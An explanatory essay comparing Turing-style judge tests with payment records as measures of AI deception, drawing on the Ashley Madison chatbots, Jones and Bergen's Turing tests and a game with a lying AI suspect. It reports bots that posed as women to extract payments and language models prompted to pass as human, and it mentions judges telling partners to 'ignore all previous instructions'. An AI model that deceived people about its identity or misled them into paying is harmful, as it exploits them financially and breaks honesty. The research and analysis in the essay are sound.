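# Measuring AI deception by what people pay instead of what judges say

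## From judges to payments: what each would measure

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and then says whether that partner is a human or a computer. Contests and laboratory experiments have followed his design ever since. These judge tests record what a person believes at the end of a conversation, and the person knows from the start that the partner may be a machine. Researchers can also study machine deception through outcome measures, which record its consequences outside the laboratory, such as whether people paid, how long they stayed with a service, and whether they complained or asked for a refund. Companies already keep most of these records for their own accounts.

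The two methods can give very different results for the same program. In 2015 hackers published source code and internal email from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The journalist Annalee Newitz examined the code in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. It contained the opening lines that automated accounts posing as women sent to men, including "hi", "hey there", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". A laboratory judge would probably not mistake this program for a person for very long. Yet men bought the credits they needed to reply, a requirement Fortune (2016) reported after the parent company confirmed the practice.

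Part of the explanation is that a judge asks questions before giving a verdict, whereas a man on Ashley Madison had to pay before he could ask any. When he pressed reply, he landed on a payment page, which Gizmodo Australia's *The Fembots Of Ashley Madison* reproduced. By then he had seen a greeting, a photograph and a profile. A greeting from a stranger looks much the same whoever wrote it, so he was deceived mainly by the photograph and the profile, and the program's poor conversation had little effect on whether he paid.

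### The chain from statement to loss

Deception that costs someone money has four steps. The first is a statement, which can be a sentence, a picture or a missing warning. The person then forms a belief from it, acts on the belief, and ends up worse off. In *Scammers and Spammers*, published in Rolling Stone, David Kushner (2016) describes a case with all four steps. Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland, received alerts that women on Ashley Madison were interested in him. He concluded that "all these women want to talk with me" and paid $100 for 1,000 credits. The women who had contacted him did not write back, and after a few months he stopped logging in.

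A judge test measures only the second step, belief. A payment record measures the third, action, and an investigator who has only that record must infer both the earlier belief and the later loss. Complaints and refund requests can provide evidence of the loss if the customer has noticed it.

To connect a payment to a belief, the investigator needs a belief check, which is a question or task that records what the person believed when they paid. Company accounts do not normally contain one. Russell's description of his belief is useful evidence, but he gave it after the leak, when he had already joined a class action against the site.

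### Deception, identity, claims and persuasion

Deceiving people means causing them to hold a false belief by saying, showing or concealing something. A seller who keeps quiet about a car's accident deceives a buyer who thinks the car is undamaged, even if everything the seller said was true. Many definitions also require the deceiver to intend the false belief. The broad definition leaves out that condition because it is hard to apply to a program that picks greetings from a list. Intent is easier to assess for the people who wrote the list. According to a comment that Newitz found in the Ashley Madison code, start times are random so that the bots "don't all pop up at the same time", which is fairly direct evidence of what the programmers were trying to achieve.

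Identity deception leads a person to believe that a machine is a human. For example, a customer might thank "Emma" on a company's chat line for staying late, not knowing that Emma is software. Claim deception leads a person to believe something false about a product, price, cause or fact, whoever is speaking. If a hotel's booking assistant says one room is left when twenty are empty, it deceives the guest even if he knows the assistant is a program. Persuasion changes what people think or do, and it does not have to involve a false belief. A chatbot that says it is a chatbot, accurately describes what a food bank does with $20 and then receives $20 has persuaded a donor without deceiving anyone.

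A single message can combine these. The Ashley Madison greetings led men to believe that a woman had written to them and that the site was full of women eager to meet them. A label reading "automated message" would have corrected the first belief but might have left the second intact.

Under the definition above, identity deception requires a false belief about who is speaking, so imitating a human is not enough. Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, discusses what the media scholar Simone Natale calls "banal deception", such as the humanlike voice of Amazon's Alexa. Owners know that Alexa is not a person and accept the voice as a convenience, so there is no identity deception, however closely the voice resembles a woman's. Collins contrasts a listener who finds out that a favorite band on Spotify is machine-made, and so has clearly been deceived, with a podcaster who knowingly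 uses computer-generated music as filler and only has to decide whether it is good enough.

### Belief without payment, and payment without belief

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Robert Epstein directed the Loebner Prize competition, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. In *From Russia, with Love*, published in Scientific American in 2007, he described corresponding for nearly four months with "Ivana", whom he had met through an online dating service. She wrote at length about her mother and friends but ignored his questions. He became seriously suspicious when she mentioned a walk in a Russian park in January and a weather site gave the temperature as 12 degrees Fahrenheit, with heavy snow. He then sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother, which suggested that he was writing to a program.

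Epstein's account mentions no payment. A researcher with only payment records would have counted him as unaffected, although he had held a false belief for months. Even a person who believes the deception will buy only if they want what is on offer, have the money and accept the price, so a program could deceive everyone it contacted and still sell nothing.

Kushner gives an example of the reverse. While reporting on fake profiles, he opened a free account on a site called UpForIt, and a user named "Luckygirl" soon asked him to chat. He paid $1.06 a day for three days to read her message. A reporter investigating bots was presumably not deceived by one, but in the site's accounts his payment would look like any other customer's. Kushner also suggests that ordinary users may have enjoyed the exchanges or not cared who was on the other end, and compares them to customers of Tokyo hostess bars,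 who pay for conversation. He does not estimate how many users this describes, and a count of payments could not provide the number because it would include both these users and those who were deceived.

### From ELIZA to Ashley Madison

The observation that people contribute to the illusion is almost as old as conversational software. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, searched each typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence into pieces around it and fitted some of the pieces into a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" could come back as "What makes you think I hate you". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, pointed out that users themselves assume the speaker knows about the subject. They credited the program with background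 knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, and he called this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

The illusion Weizenbaum had in mind was of being heard and understood, which is different from believing that a human is typing. Weizenbaum (1967) recalled in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that his secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room, as people do when they talk to a confidant. IEEE Spectrum adds that users' sense of intimacy persisted despite Weizenbaum's explanations. The 1966 paper also mentions some users who were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But these users were not going about their ordinary business, because Weizenbaum's instructions told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to leave that role.

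In *Alan Turing and Ashley Madison*, a column for Microsoft's developer magazine, David Platt (2015) connected this history to the dating bots. He thought ELIZA's users took an active part in their own deception, which goes somewhat further than Weizenbaum's remark about feeling understood. He argued that "the calculus changes when the human subjects want to be deceived", and joked that the bots had passed the Turing test, at least for desperate men hearing what they wanted to hear. Epstein likewise admitted, "I had wanted to believe". This desire helps explain why so little evidence was enough, but a man who wants to believe something false, and comes to believe it, is still deceived. Platt's joke also infers what the men believed from the fact that they subscribed, without any check of their beliefs.

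A few months later Kushner wrote that such bots "aren't being created to pass the Turing Test" but to make the customer want to keep chatting. He quoted the chatbot designer Bruce Wilcox as saying that people who go online to talk about sex "don't require a lot of convincing". These are the judgments of a reporter and an engineer, and neither is based on an experiment. But if they are right, a program's score with judges is a poor guide to how much money it can take from customers.

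### Tests that use money to measure ability

The "economic Turing test" is about work, although its name suggests a payment-based measure of deception. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described it in July 2025 in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI*. According to the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), an employer takes on an agent for a particular job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would use the term "transformative AI" once machines could pass for about half of all jobs, weighted by money.

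Mann said that he did not invent the test, and he had discussed the idea a month earlier in another podcast, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a related "employment test," asking whether programs could perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute reprinted the passage.

Mann's version does involve deception about identity, since the employer takes the machine for a person, but the concealment serves only to keep prejudice out of the employer's judgment. An employer who knew from the first day that it was a machine, and kept it because its work was good, would have learned just as much about whether it could replace a worker. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) studied that question without concealment in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded AI models on the regular tasks of their own research group, Epoch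 AI, by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models scored 65% on average.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed using money differently, to test what a machine can accomplish. The machine would receive $100,000 and have a few months to turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform. It could reach the target by selling good products or by lying about bad ones, so the final balance would not measure deception.

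### What would have happened otherwise

A claim that a deception caused a payment depends on what would have happened without the deception. Suppose a dating site's bots write to 1,000 new members, and 80 of them buy credits. Attribution, which assigns each purchase to the last contact before it, would assign all 80 sales to the bots, but some of those members would have bought credits anyway. Nobody can observe what each member would have done without the message, called the counterfactual, because they all received it.

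Random assignment solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. Researchers choose at random who receives which message. With enough people, the groups are similar in age, income, loneliness and every other respect, including those nobody thought to record. If one group then buys more than another by more than chance would explain, the messages are the likely cause.

Imagine that the site randomly divides 3,000 new members into three equal groups. The first receives no message, and 20 members buy credits. The second receives a message with a clear label saying that a program sent it, and 35 buy. The third receives the same message without the label, and 80 buy. Two subtractions then answer two different questions:

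- Incremental effect of the unlabeled message: 80 − 20 = 60 purchases per 1,000 members. These purchases would not have happened without the machine's contact.
- Disclosure gap: 80 − 35 = 45 purchases per 1,000 members. This is the difference between people who did not receive the information about the machine and people who did.

Comparing the second and third groups is a disclosure experiment, and the gap of 45 purchases is the closest measure of how identity deception affects sales. The gap could be too large if the label put off members who had already guessed the truth and did not mind until the site reminded them, or too small if other members overlooked the label and remained deceived.

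### Arguments for and against payments as evidence

One argument for measuring payments is that payers have something to lose. Russell's mistake cost him $100, while a judge who guesses wrong loses nothing. This gives payers some reason to be careful, and a judge's performance may not show how careful people are with their own money.

Customers are also not on the alert. A judge looks for a machine because the organizers have said there may be one. Epstein knew the methods of such contests as well as anybody, but in private life he took nearly four months to try the line of random keystrokes that exposed Ivana. His is a single case, and he had romantic reasons not to look hard. Still, most people who encounter a machine in daily life are more like Epstein at home than like a contest judge.

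Payments are hard to attribute to deception alone because they have many causes. Before any bot contacted Russell, he had seen an advertisement claiming 36 million members, he was going through a divorce, and he already thought his chances were better online. His $100 payment reflects all of this together. Random assignment can separate such causes, but it requires running an experiment, and ordinary sales records don't come from one.

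The remaining objection is that outcome measures register harm only after the victim discovers it. A payment looks the same whether or not the customer got what he paid for, so evidence of loss has to come from complaints and refund requests. Russell at first took the silence for ordinary rejection, and he learned about the bots from the leak. Embarrassment can suppress complaints even after discovery. Kushner notes that few men will want to tell a credit card company that they were trying to have an affair. UpForIt's fine print gave customers another reason to keep quiet, because anyone who reversed a charge risked being put on card processors' blacklists.

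## Laboratory tests in which judges look for the machine

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the three-person game Turing used to explain his test in his 1950 paper. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and knows them only as X and Y. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, who finally says which is which. A computer then takes the man's part, with a human as its rival, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. On this reading, the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as a man imitating a woman does, whatever that rate is.

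Most researchers now leave out the first game. In the modern three-party test, a judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and tries to pick the human. If judges pick the machine about half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. On BBC radio in 1952, Turing described a two-party version in which a jury questions a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a computer. Researchers usually replace the jury with one judge.

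Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Others later treated this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014, the organizers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by that standard. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, set stricter conditions. It offered $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that passed different versions of the test, but no program won either sum.

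### Two-party tests of GPT-4

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have run a series of tests on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group served as human witnesses, whom the judges questioned. The other four groups were judges, and each judge had one five-minute conversation with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human.

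The two GPT models received a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions, to play a young person who wrote very briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and did not take the game too seriously. The software also delayed the programs' messages according to their length, because an instant reply would have revealed that they were machines.

Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games (95% interval 44% to 63%). The rate was 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA (15% to 31%) and 67% for real humans. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) later published the study under the same title with a replication, in which judges took the newer GPT-4o for a human in about three quarters of 63 games.

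The judges in the 2024 study most often relied on style, citing spelling, capital letters, tone and similar features for 43% of their verdicts. They cited social or emotional qualities such as humor for 24%, and only 10% of the reasons concerned knowledge or reasoning. Judges who thought they were talking to a machine often wrote that the partner was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality, and they made the same complaints about real people.

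### Ability to tell and readiness to suspect

These judges mistook a third of the humans for machines. A verdict therefore depends on both how well the judge can recognize a machine and how ready the judge is to suspect one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two.

Suppose that two panels question the same 100 machines and the same 100 humans:

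| Panel | Machines it calls "machine" | Humans it calls "machine" | Correct verdicts | Machines' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 10 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 50% |
| Suspicious | 90 | 50 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 10% |

Both panels are right 70% of the time, but the machines pass half their games with the first panel and a tenth with the second. The second panel answers "machine" more often, whether it is judging a human or a machine. A researcher who saw only the pass rates would wrongly conclude that it was much better at telling humans from machines.

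The standard measure of ability, written d′, compares the rate of correct alarms with the rate of false ones:

d′ = z(machines called "machine") − z(humans called "machine")

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 for the trusting panel and 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 for the suspicious panel, so the two are equally good at spotting the machine. The criterion measures how ready a panel is to suspect. It is the average of the panel's two z values with the sign reversed, or 0.64 for the trusting panel and −0.64 for the suspicious one.

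The same calculation qualifies the title of the 2024 study. Judges called GPT-4 a machine in 46% of its games and called humans machines in 33% of theirs, so d′ is about 0.34, compared with about 1.2 for ELIZA. Judges could recognize GPT-4 slightly better than chance, and Jones and Bergen found that humans passed significantly more often. Their statement that people were no better than chance refers to GPT-4's pass rate, which was close to 50%, but a 50% pass rate shows that judges cannot tell machines from humans only if humans also pass half the time.

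Judges' readiness to suspect a machine can also change during an experiment. In an earlier public test on the web, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the judge had met a machine in each of the previous three. Users had told the researchers that after such a run they assumed the next partner was a machine too.

AI models that act as judges lean more strongly toward one answer. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, several models classified most conversations as human, while another leaned toward machine. A judge that rarely classifies anything as a machine will pass almost any imitation, including a poor one.

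### The three-party test

The three-party version mostly removes this problem. The judge knows that exactly one partner is a machine and has to choose, so general suspicion cannot change the score. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first circulated in 2025) used this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. Rounds lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages.

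Some models received a persona prompt describing an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background about the game and recent news. A later study with 205 people from Prolific extended the games to a fixed 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

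| Program and prompt | Time limit | Judges chose it as the human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% (185 of 254) | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 56% (139 of 247) | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 5 minutes | 38% (47 of 123) | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 5 minutes | 35% (50 of 141) | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% (31 of 133) | 17–31% |
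| GPT-4o, minimal | 5 minutes | 22% (27 of 125) | 15–30% |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% (89 of 150) | 51–67% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 56% (84 of 151) | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% (16 of 95) | 11–26% |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts as if every game were independent. Each judge played several games, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

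The human win rate in each row is 100% minus the machine's, because a judge who rejects the machine chooses the person. Real people won only 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can match their idea of a human better than an ordinary person does. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

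Judges made small talk in 61% of games, more often than they tried any other approach, and questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly. Judges did best when they typed something strange, as Epstein did with his random keystrokes to Ivana, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

### Longer games, newer models and other judges

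Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result. They put no time limit on the game, kept the players in separate rooms at a New Zealand university and ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo. Judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of the games. In 37 further games, in which men imitated women, judges were right only 16 times. The machine therefore fooled judges far less often than the men did, which was Turing's own benchmark. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed.

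Their own data give this explanation little support, since judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. The prompt may matter more. It limited GPT-4-Turbo to formal answers of at most two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy character that worked in San Diego. GPT-4o also did badly without a persona in the San Diego tests. Time may still have some effect. Among judges from Prolific, LLaMa with the persona won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, but that drop could be due to chance.

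A Finnish experiment in May 2026 tested a newer model in much longer games, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The model wrote its own role prompt from a description of the experiment, so no researcher had to invent a persona for it. In the 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is small, so 17 correct answers out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

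Many of the Finnish judges made mistakes because they trusted colloquial language. Verdicts based on wording, grammar or slang were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models, but they tried this in only 24 of 178 exchanges.

Judges who know the person being imitated might be harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, but with so few rounds, this result can't be distinguished from guessing.

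As of December 2026, models with a suitable prompt pass as human in typed conversations of up to 15 minutes with ordinary judges, and the Finnish games suggest that they can pass for considerably longer. Passing seems harder in speech, since human judges in *Human or Machine?* were about 73% accurate. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to tasks such as captioning images and estimating colors, with 1,916 human judges. Jones and Bergen note that experts in AI or psychology have yet to be tried as judges.

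A machine can pass with ordinary judges and still leave clues in the conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), AI models read pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and had to pick the human one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about 78% of the time.

### Would an unalerted customer do worse?

Judge tests have two advantages over payment records. The experimenter knows who was on the other end of every conversation, and the judge states a belief directly, often with a reason.

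The drawback of this control is that judges are on the alert and have nothing at stake. Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that judges know one of their two partners is an AI, so they start by giving each a 50% chance of being the machine.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) paid for correct answers in one of two tests. In the simple test, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a flat 50 cents. In the enhanced test, people compared a human and a machine for five minutes and could earn another 50 cents by telling which was which. Against a small model with a humanlike prompt, accuracy was 44% (18 of 41) in the simple test and 71% (22 of 31) in the enhanced test. But the enhanced test also added time, a quiz on the instructions and a human for comparison, so it is unclear how much of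 the gain came from the money.

Defenders of judge tests reply that alertness makes the tests stricter, because a machine that fools someone looking for machines should also fool someone who isn't. Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their results probably set a lower bound on deception in ordinary life, where people may not be looking for it.

This reply assumes that people who are less suspicious are still as able to tell machines from humans. If they are, lower suspicion means more deception. Under signal detection theory, customers with the same ability as the two panels above, a d′ of 1.28, who wrongly suspected only one human in 100 would notice about 15 of 100 machines and miss the other 85.

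That condition may fail because a customer with $100 at stake might check a photograph, ask for a phone call or wait a week before paying, and a judge with five minutes can't do any of this. The machine may differ too. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its chat games while playing a slangy young character, which a company's sales assistant probably wouldn't do. With the minimal prompt, the same model won only 35%.

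The reply also covers only machines that pass, so it does not apply to crude programs such as the Ashley Madison bots.

A randomized experiment could test the reply directly. Researchers would give people an ordinary task, such as arranging a repair by chat, and warn a random half that their partner might be a machine. Some partners in both halves would be human, so that researchers could measure false suspicion. Researchers would have to wait until the conversation was over to ask people whether they thought their partner was a machine, because the question itself raises suspicion. If the defenders are right, the unwarned half would miss more of the machines. Researchers could also randomly assign some people to lose their own money if they trust the wrong partner, to test whether stakes make people more careful. The section on donations and requests describes a study of week-long conversations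 in which participants were not warned.

### Judging which machine is lying

These tests all concern identity deception, but some researchers have changed the judge's task to include claim deception. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game with two AI suspects. In one story, one of a science festival's two chatbots is responsible for an offensive message sent from the festival's email account. Both suspects run on GPT-4.1, but one is instructed to tell the truth and the other is allowed to lie. The player can ask each suspect up to four questions and then shuts one off.

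Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games over three days and caught the deceiver in 235 of them (56.6%), slightly better than guessing. Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players who accused a suspect outright were right less often than the others (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

The deceptive suspect answered with a question of its own three times as often as the truthful one, used more hedging words such as "perhaps", and wrote slightly shorter replies. A simple statistical classifier using only these features picked the deceiver in 75.6% of games. Choosing the suspect who used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. The classifier had an advantage over the players because it was trained on other games whose answers were known. Still, most players concentrated on alibis and facts, when the most useful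 evidence was how the suspects answered.

Candussio and colleagues measured whether players could identify the suspect who was allowed to lie, which is not quite the same as whether they believed a lie. That suspect could also tell the truth whenever it seemed more convincing, so a player might choose wrongly without believing any particular false statement. To measure claim deception, the researchers would have to ask players after each answer what they believed about the email account and compare their replies with the story's hidden facts.

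## Ashley Madison: bots measured by the purchases that followed

The leaked Ashley Madison files include figures on what men bought after the company's bots wrote to them, which judge tests don't measure. No judge tested the bots, so nobody knows how they would have scored in a laboratory. Some of the leaked figures suggest that the bots' real effect on sales was a little under half. News reports put it higher because they treated another figure from the leak, 80%, as the share of new business that the bots produced.

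### From free account to paywall

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, sued the site's owner and settled with it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes what a new member encountered. A welcome message told him that the site had "thousands of women" in his city looking for an affair. He could search profiles, view photographs and receive greetings called winks for free, but he had to buy credits to send a message or start a chat. A package cost between $60 and $290, according to a September 2015 article by Newitz quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015).

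Many of the women a male user saw on Ashley Madison did not exist. Employees made their profiles, which they called Angels, from the photographs and details of members who had not used the site for at least a year. In 2012 one employee asked about using the same photographs in different states, and a colleague, Sandra Simpson, said no because members travel and might notice the duplicates. In the emails, which Gizmodo published, Simpson also wanted something personal in most profiles and objected to a batch in which every woman had declined to state her ethnicity.

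An Angel profile stayed inactive until a program that the company called an engager used it to contact a man. The code Gizmodo examined called for a chat engager in every state or province with non-paying men, and many members could hear from one every few minutes. New members seeking women also received bot mail every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The developers had to exempt the engagers from the site's spam sweeps.

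The FTC found that these messages went to members who had no credits. The data analyst Haze Deng explained in an email to the chief executive, Noel Biderman, that the bots stopped answering a man once he paid. This is probably why the women who had approached Christopher Russell, the bar owner in Maryland, never wrote back. Deng calculated that men who had bought credits paid to write to 16 to 18 different women on average, and that each woman had about a 35% chance of being a bot. The average customer therefore wrote to about six bots. If every choice carried the same odds, only about one in 1,000 men who wrote to 16 women would have avoided bots. Deng still thought the ratio "reasonable", because a bot that never replied could not lead a customer on indefinitely.

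Newitz did find one program for men who had already paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair". It apparently chatted with the customer, urged him to spend credits and then passed him to an outside partner, which may have supplied a real person.

### A count of women that turned out to be a count of bots

In their first article on the leak, in August 2015, Newitz estimated that only about 12,000 of the site's 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active women. Luckerson (2015) reported the estimate in Fortune under the title *There are almost no active female users on Ashley Madison*, and it spread widely.

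The estimate depended on a misreading of three database columns with names such as "bc_chat_last_time". Newitz thought they recorded when a member had last checked messages or tried to start a chat. Millions of men had dates in these columns and very few women did, so women seemed hardly to use the site. The software developer Jake Perkowski and a commenter using the name Mr. Falcon, who had both studied the source code, then pointed out that the columns recorded when a bot had last contacted the member. Few women had dates there because the programmers had aimed the bots at men.

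In a published correction, Newitz reported that the database marked 70,572 accounts as "hosts" for bots, all but 43 of them female. Of about 31 million men, bots had sent mail to 20 million and approached about 11 million in chat. The FTC's lower figure of 28,417 covers fake profiles on the site in 2014, while Newitz counted every host account in the leaked database.

The correction also showed that the hackers had released only four of the 550 data tables mentioned in the source code. Those four show which men the bots contacted, but not whether the men answered or how many real women wrote to them. To link bots to purchases, reporters had to rely on figures that managers and analysts had summarized in company emails.

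### Two meanings of "80 percent"

In September 2015, Newitz reported from these emails that 80% of first purchases were "a result of a man trying to contact a bot" or opening a message from one. Reed (2015), in *How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots*, quoted this claim, and Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters*, made a similar one. Kushner instead wrote that an Angel had contacted about 80% of paying customers.

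These figures measure different things. Suppose a man ignores a wink from an Angel and later buys credits to answer a real woman. Kushner's 80% would include him because a bot had contacted him at some point, but Newitz's would not, because he bought the credits to answer someone else.

The breakdown of the figure favors Newitz's version. According to Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business*, 59% of the buyers paid after a bot had contacted them, and another 21% paid to write to a fake profile. Newitz also reported that 19% of paying men joined after talking to a real woman. The three shares add up to 99%, as you would expect if an analyst put each first purchase into one category according to what led up to it. If the analyst had counted everyone who ever heard from a bot and everyone who ever heard from a real woman, many men would have been in both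 groups, and the total could have gone well over 100%. The 21% don't fit Kushner's wording either, since a man can pay to approach a fake profile that never approached him.

The documents therefore support attribution, which means counting first purchases by the contact that came before them. They don't establish that the contact caused the purchases, as Newitz's phrase "a result of" implies. Where the engagers were active, new members heard from them constantly. A man who joined intending to buy credits would probably have received a bot's greeting before he bought them, and the analyst would have counted his purchase among the 80%.

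One of the company's engineers used similar reasoning in a plan to pay real women for chatting with men. A woman would have earned 5% of what a man paid if she engaged him within 20 to 30 minutes of his purchase. The plan would have rewarded her for this timing even if he had already decided to buy. The company does not appear to have adopted it.

### What happened when the bots went off in Canada

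Estimating the bots' incremental effect requires sales figures from a time or place without them, and Canada provided both. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduces a graph from an email thread of April 26, 2012, between Biderman and his chief operating officer, Rizwan Jiwan. The company turned off its Canadian bots in early 2011, and revenue there dropped sharply. When it turned them back on 14 months later, revenue rose from roughly $60,000 a month to $110,500. Another graph in the thread showed that the conversion rate, the share of guests who became paying customers, fell and rose at the same times.

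If $60,000 is what men would have spent without the bots, the calculation is short:

- Incremental revenue: $110,500 − $60,000 = $50,500 a month.
- Incremental share: $50,500 ÷ $110,500 = about 46% of revenue.

If the bots had brought in 80% of revenue, turning them off would have left only about $22,000 a month. Andrew Conru, the owner of the competing dating site Adult Friend Finder, told Kushner that his company "could probably double our revenue simply by using bots", which would also be an incremental share of about 50%.

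The 46% and 80% figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 80% refers to first purchases, while the 46% is based on revenue, which also includes money from returning customers. The company said these customers accounted for 70% of revenue (Fortune, 2015). The engagers wrote to men without credits, so they probably influenced first purchases more than later ones, and may have caused well over 46% of first purchases. The conversion rate would be a better comparison, but Gizmodo reports only the direction of its change.

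According to Gizmodo, the company turned off the engagers, which sent the messages, but it may have left the fake profiles in the search results. Men who found an Angel on their own would then have kept buying credits to write to her. If so, the 46% should be compared with the 59% who bought after a bot contacted them, and attribution would have exaggerated the bots' effect by much less.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single country and a leaked chart, with no explanation of how the company calculated the revenue. There was no control group, so a new price, an advertising campaign or the growth of the site could have affected sales at the same time. But revenue fell when the bots stopped and rose when they returned. Any other cause would have had to follow the same timetable, which makes coincidence less likely.

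The period after the restart was also short. Fourteen months from early 2011 ends in spring 2012, so an email thread from April 26 could have covered a couple of months at most. By the restart, men in Canada had been signing up for more than a year without hearing from an engager. If the bots wrote to all of them at once, some of the increase was a one-time gain, and the lasting effect was smaller than 46%. The lasting effect could also have been larger, because the new customers had little time so far to come back for more credits.

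The company could easily have run a much better test by switching off its bots in a random half of the about 1,500 states and provinces where they operated. A worldwide price change or a seasonal rise would then have affected both halves alike. After the developers changed the code to stop the chat bots from approaching men seeking men, those men could also have served as a rough comparison group. If their spending had fallen along with everyone else's, something other than the bots would have caused the drop.

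US revenue provides a cruder check. The FTC states that the company used engager profiles in the US until August 2014, yet the site took in an estimated $47.4 million there in 2015. A large part of its income evidently did not depend on new messages from American bots, though some of that money may have come from men the bots had drawn in years earlier. VICE also reports that an Ernst & Young review found American users chatting with bots based in other countries until late 2015.

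### An estimate from who received bot mail

A method from epidemiology allows a separate estimate, from the counts of bot mail, of the share of purchases that bots caused. Researchers studying a disease can compare how common smoking is among patients and in the whole population. From this they calculate the attributable share, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without smoking. On Ashley Madison, the exposure is a message from a bot and the outcome is a purchase.

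The calculation needs the share of buyers whom bots had contacted, which is 80% in Kushner's version, and the share of all men whom they had contacted, which is 20 million out of 31 million by Newitz's count. Scaled down to 3,100 men, with 100 buyers chosen as a round number, the figures are:

| | Men | Buyers | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received bot mail | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| Received none | 1,100 | 20 | 1.8% |

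Men who had received bot mail were about 2.2 times as likely to buy. If they had bought at the same rate as the other men, only about 36 of the 2,000 would have paid. The remaining 44 purchases are attributable to the bots, which is 44% of the total. This share doesn't depend on the choice of 100 buyers, because having 200 would double both rates.

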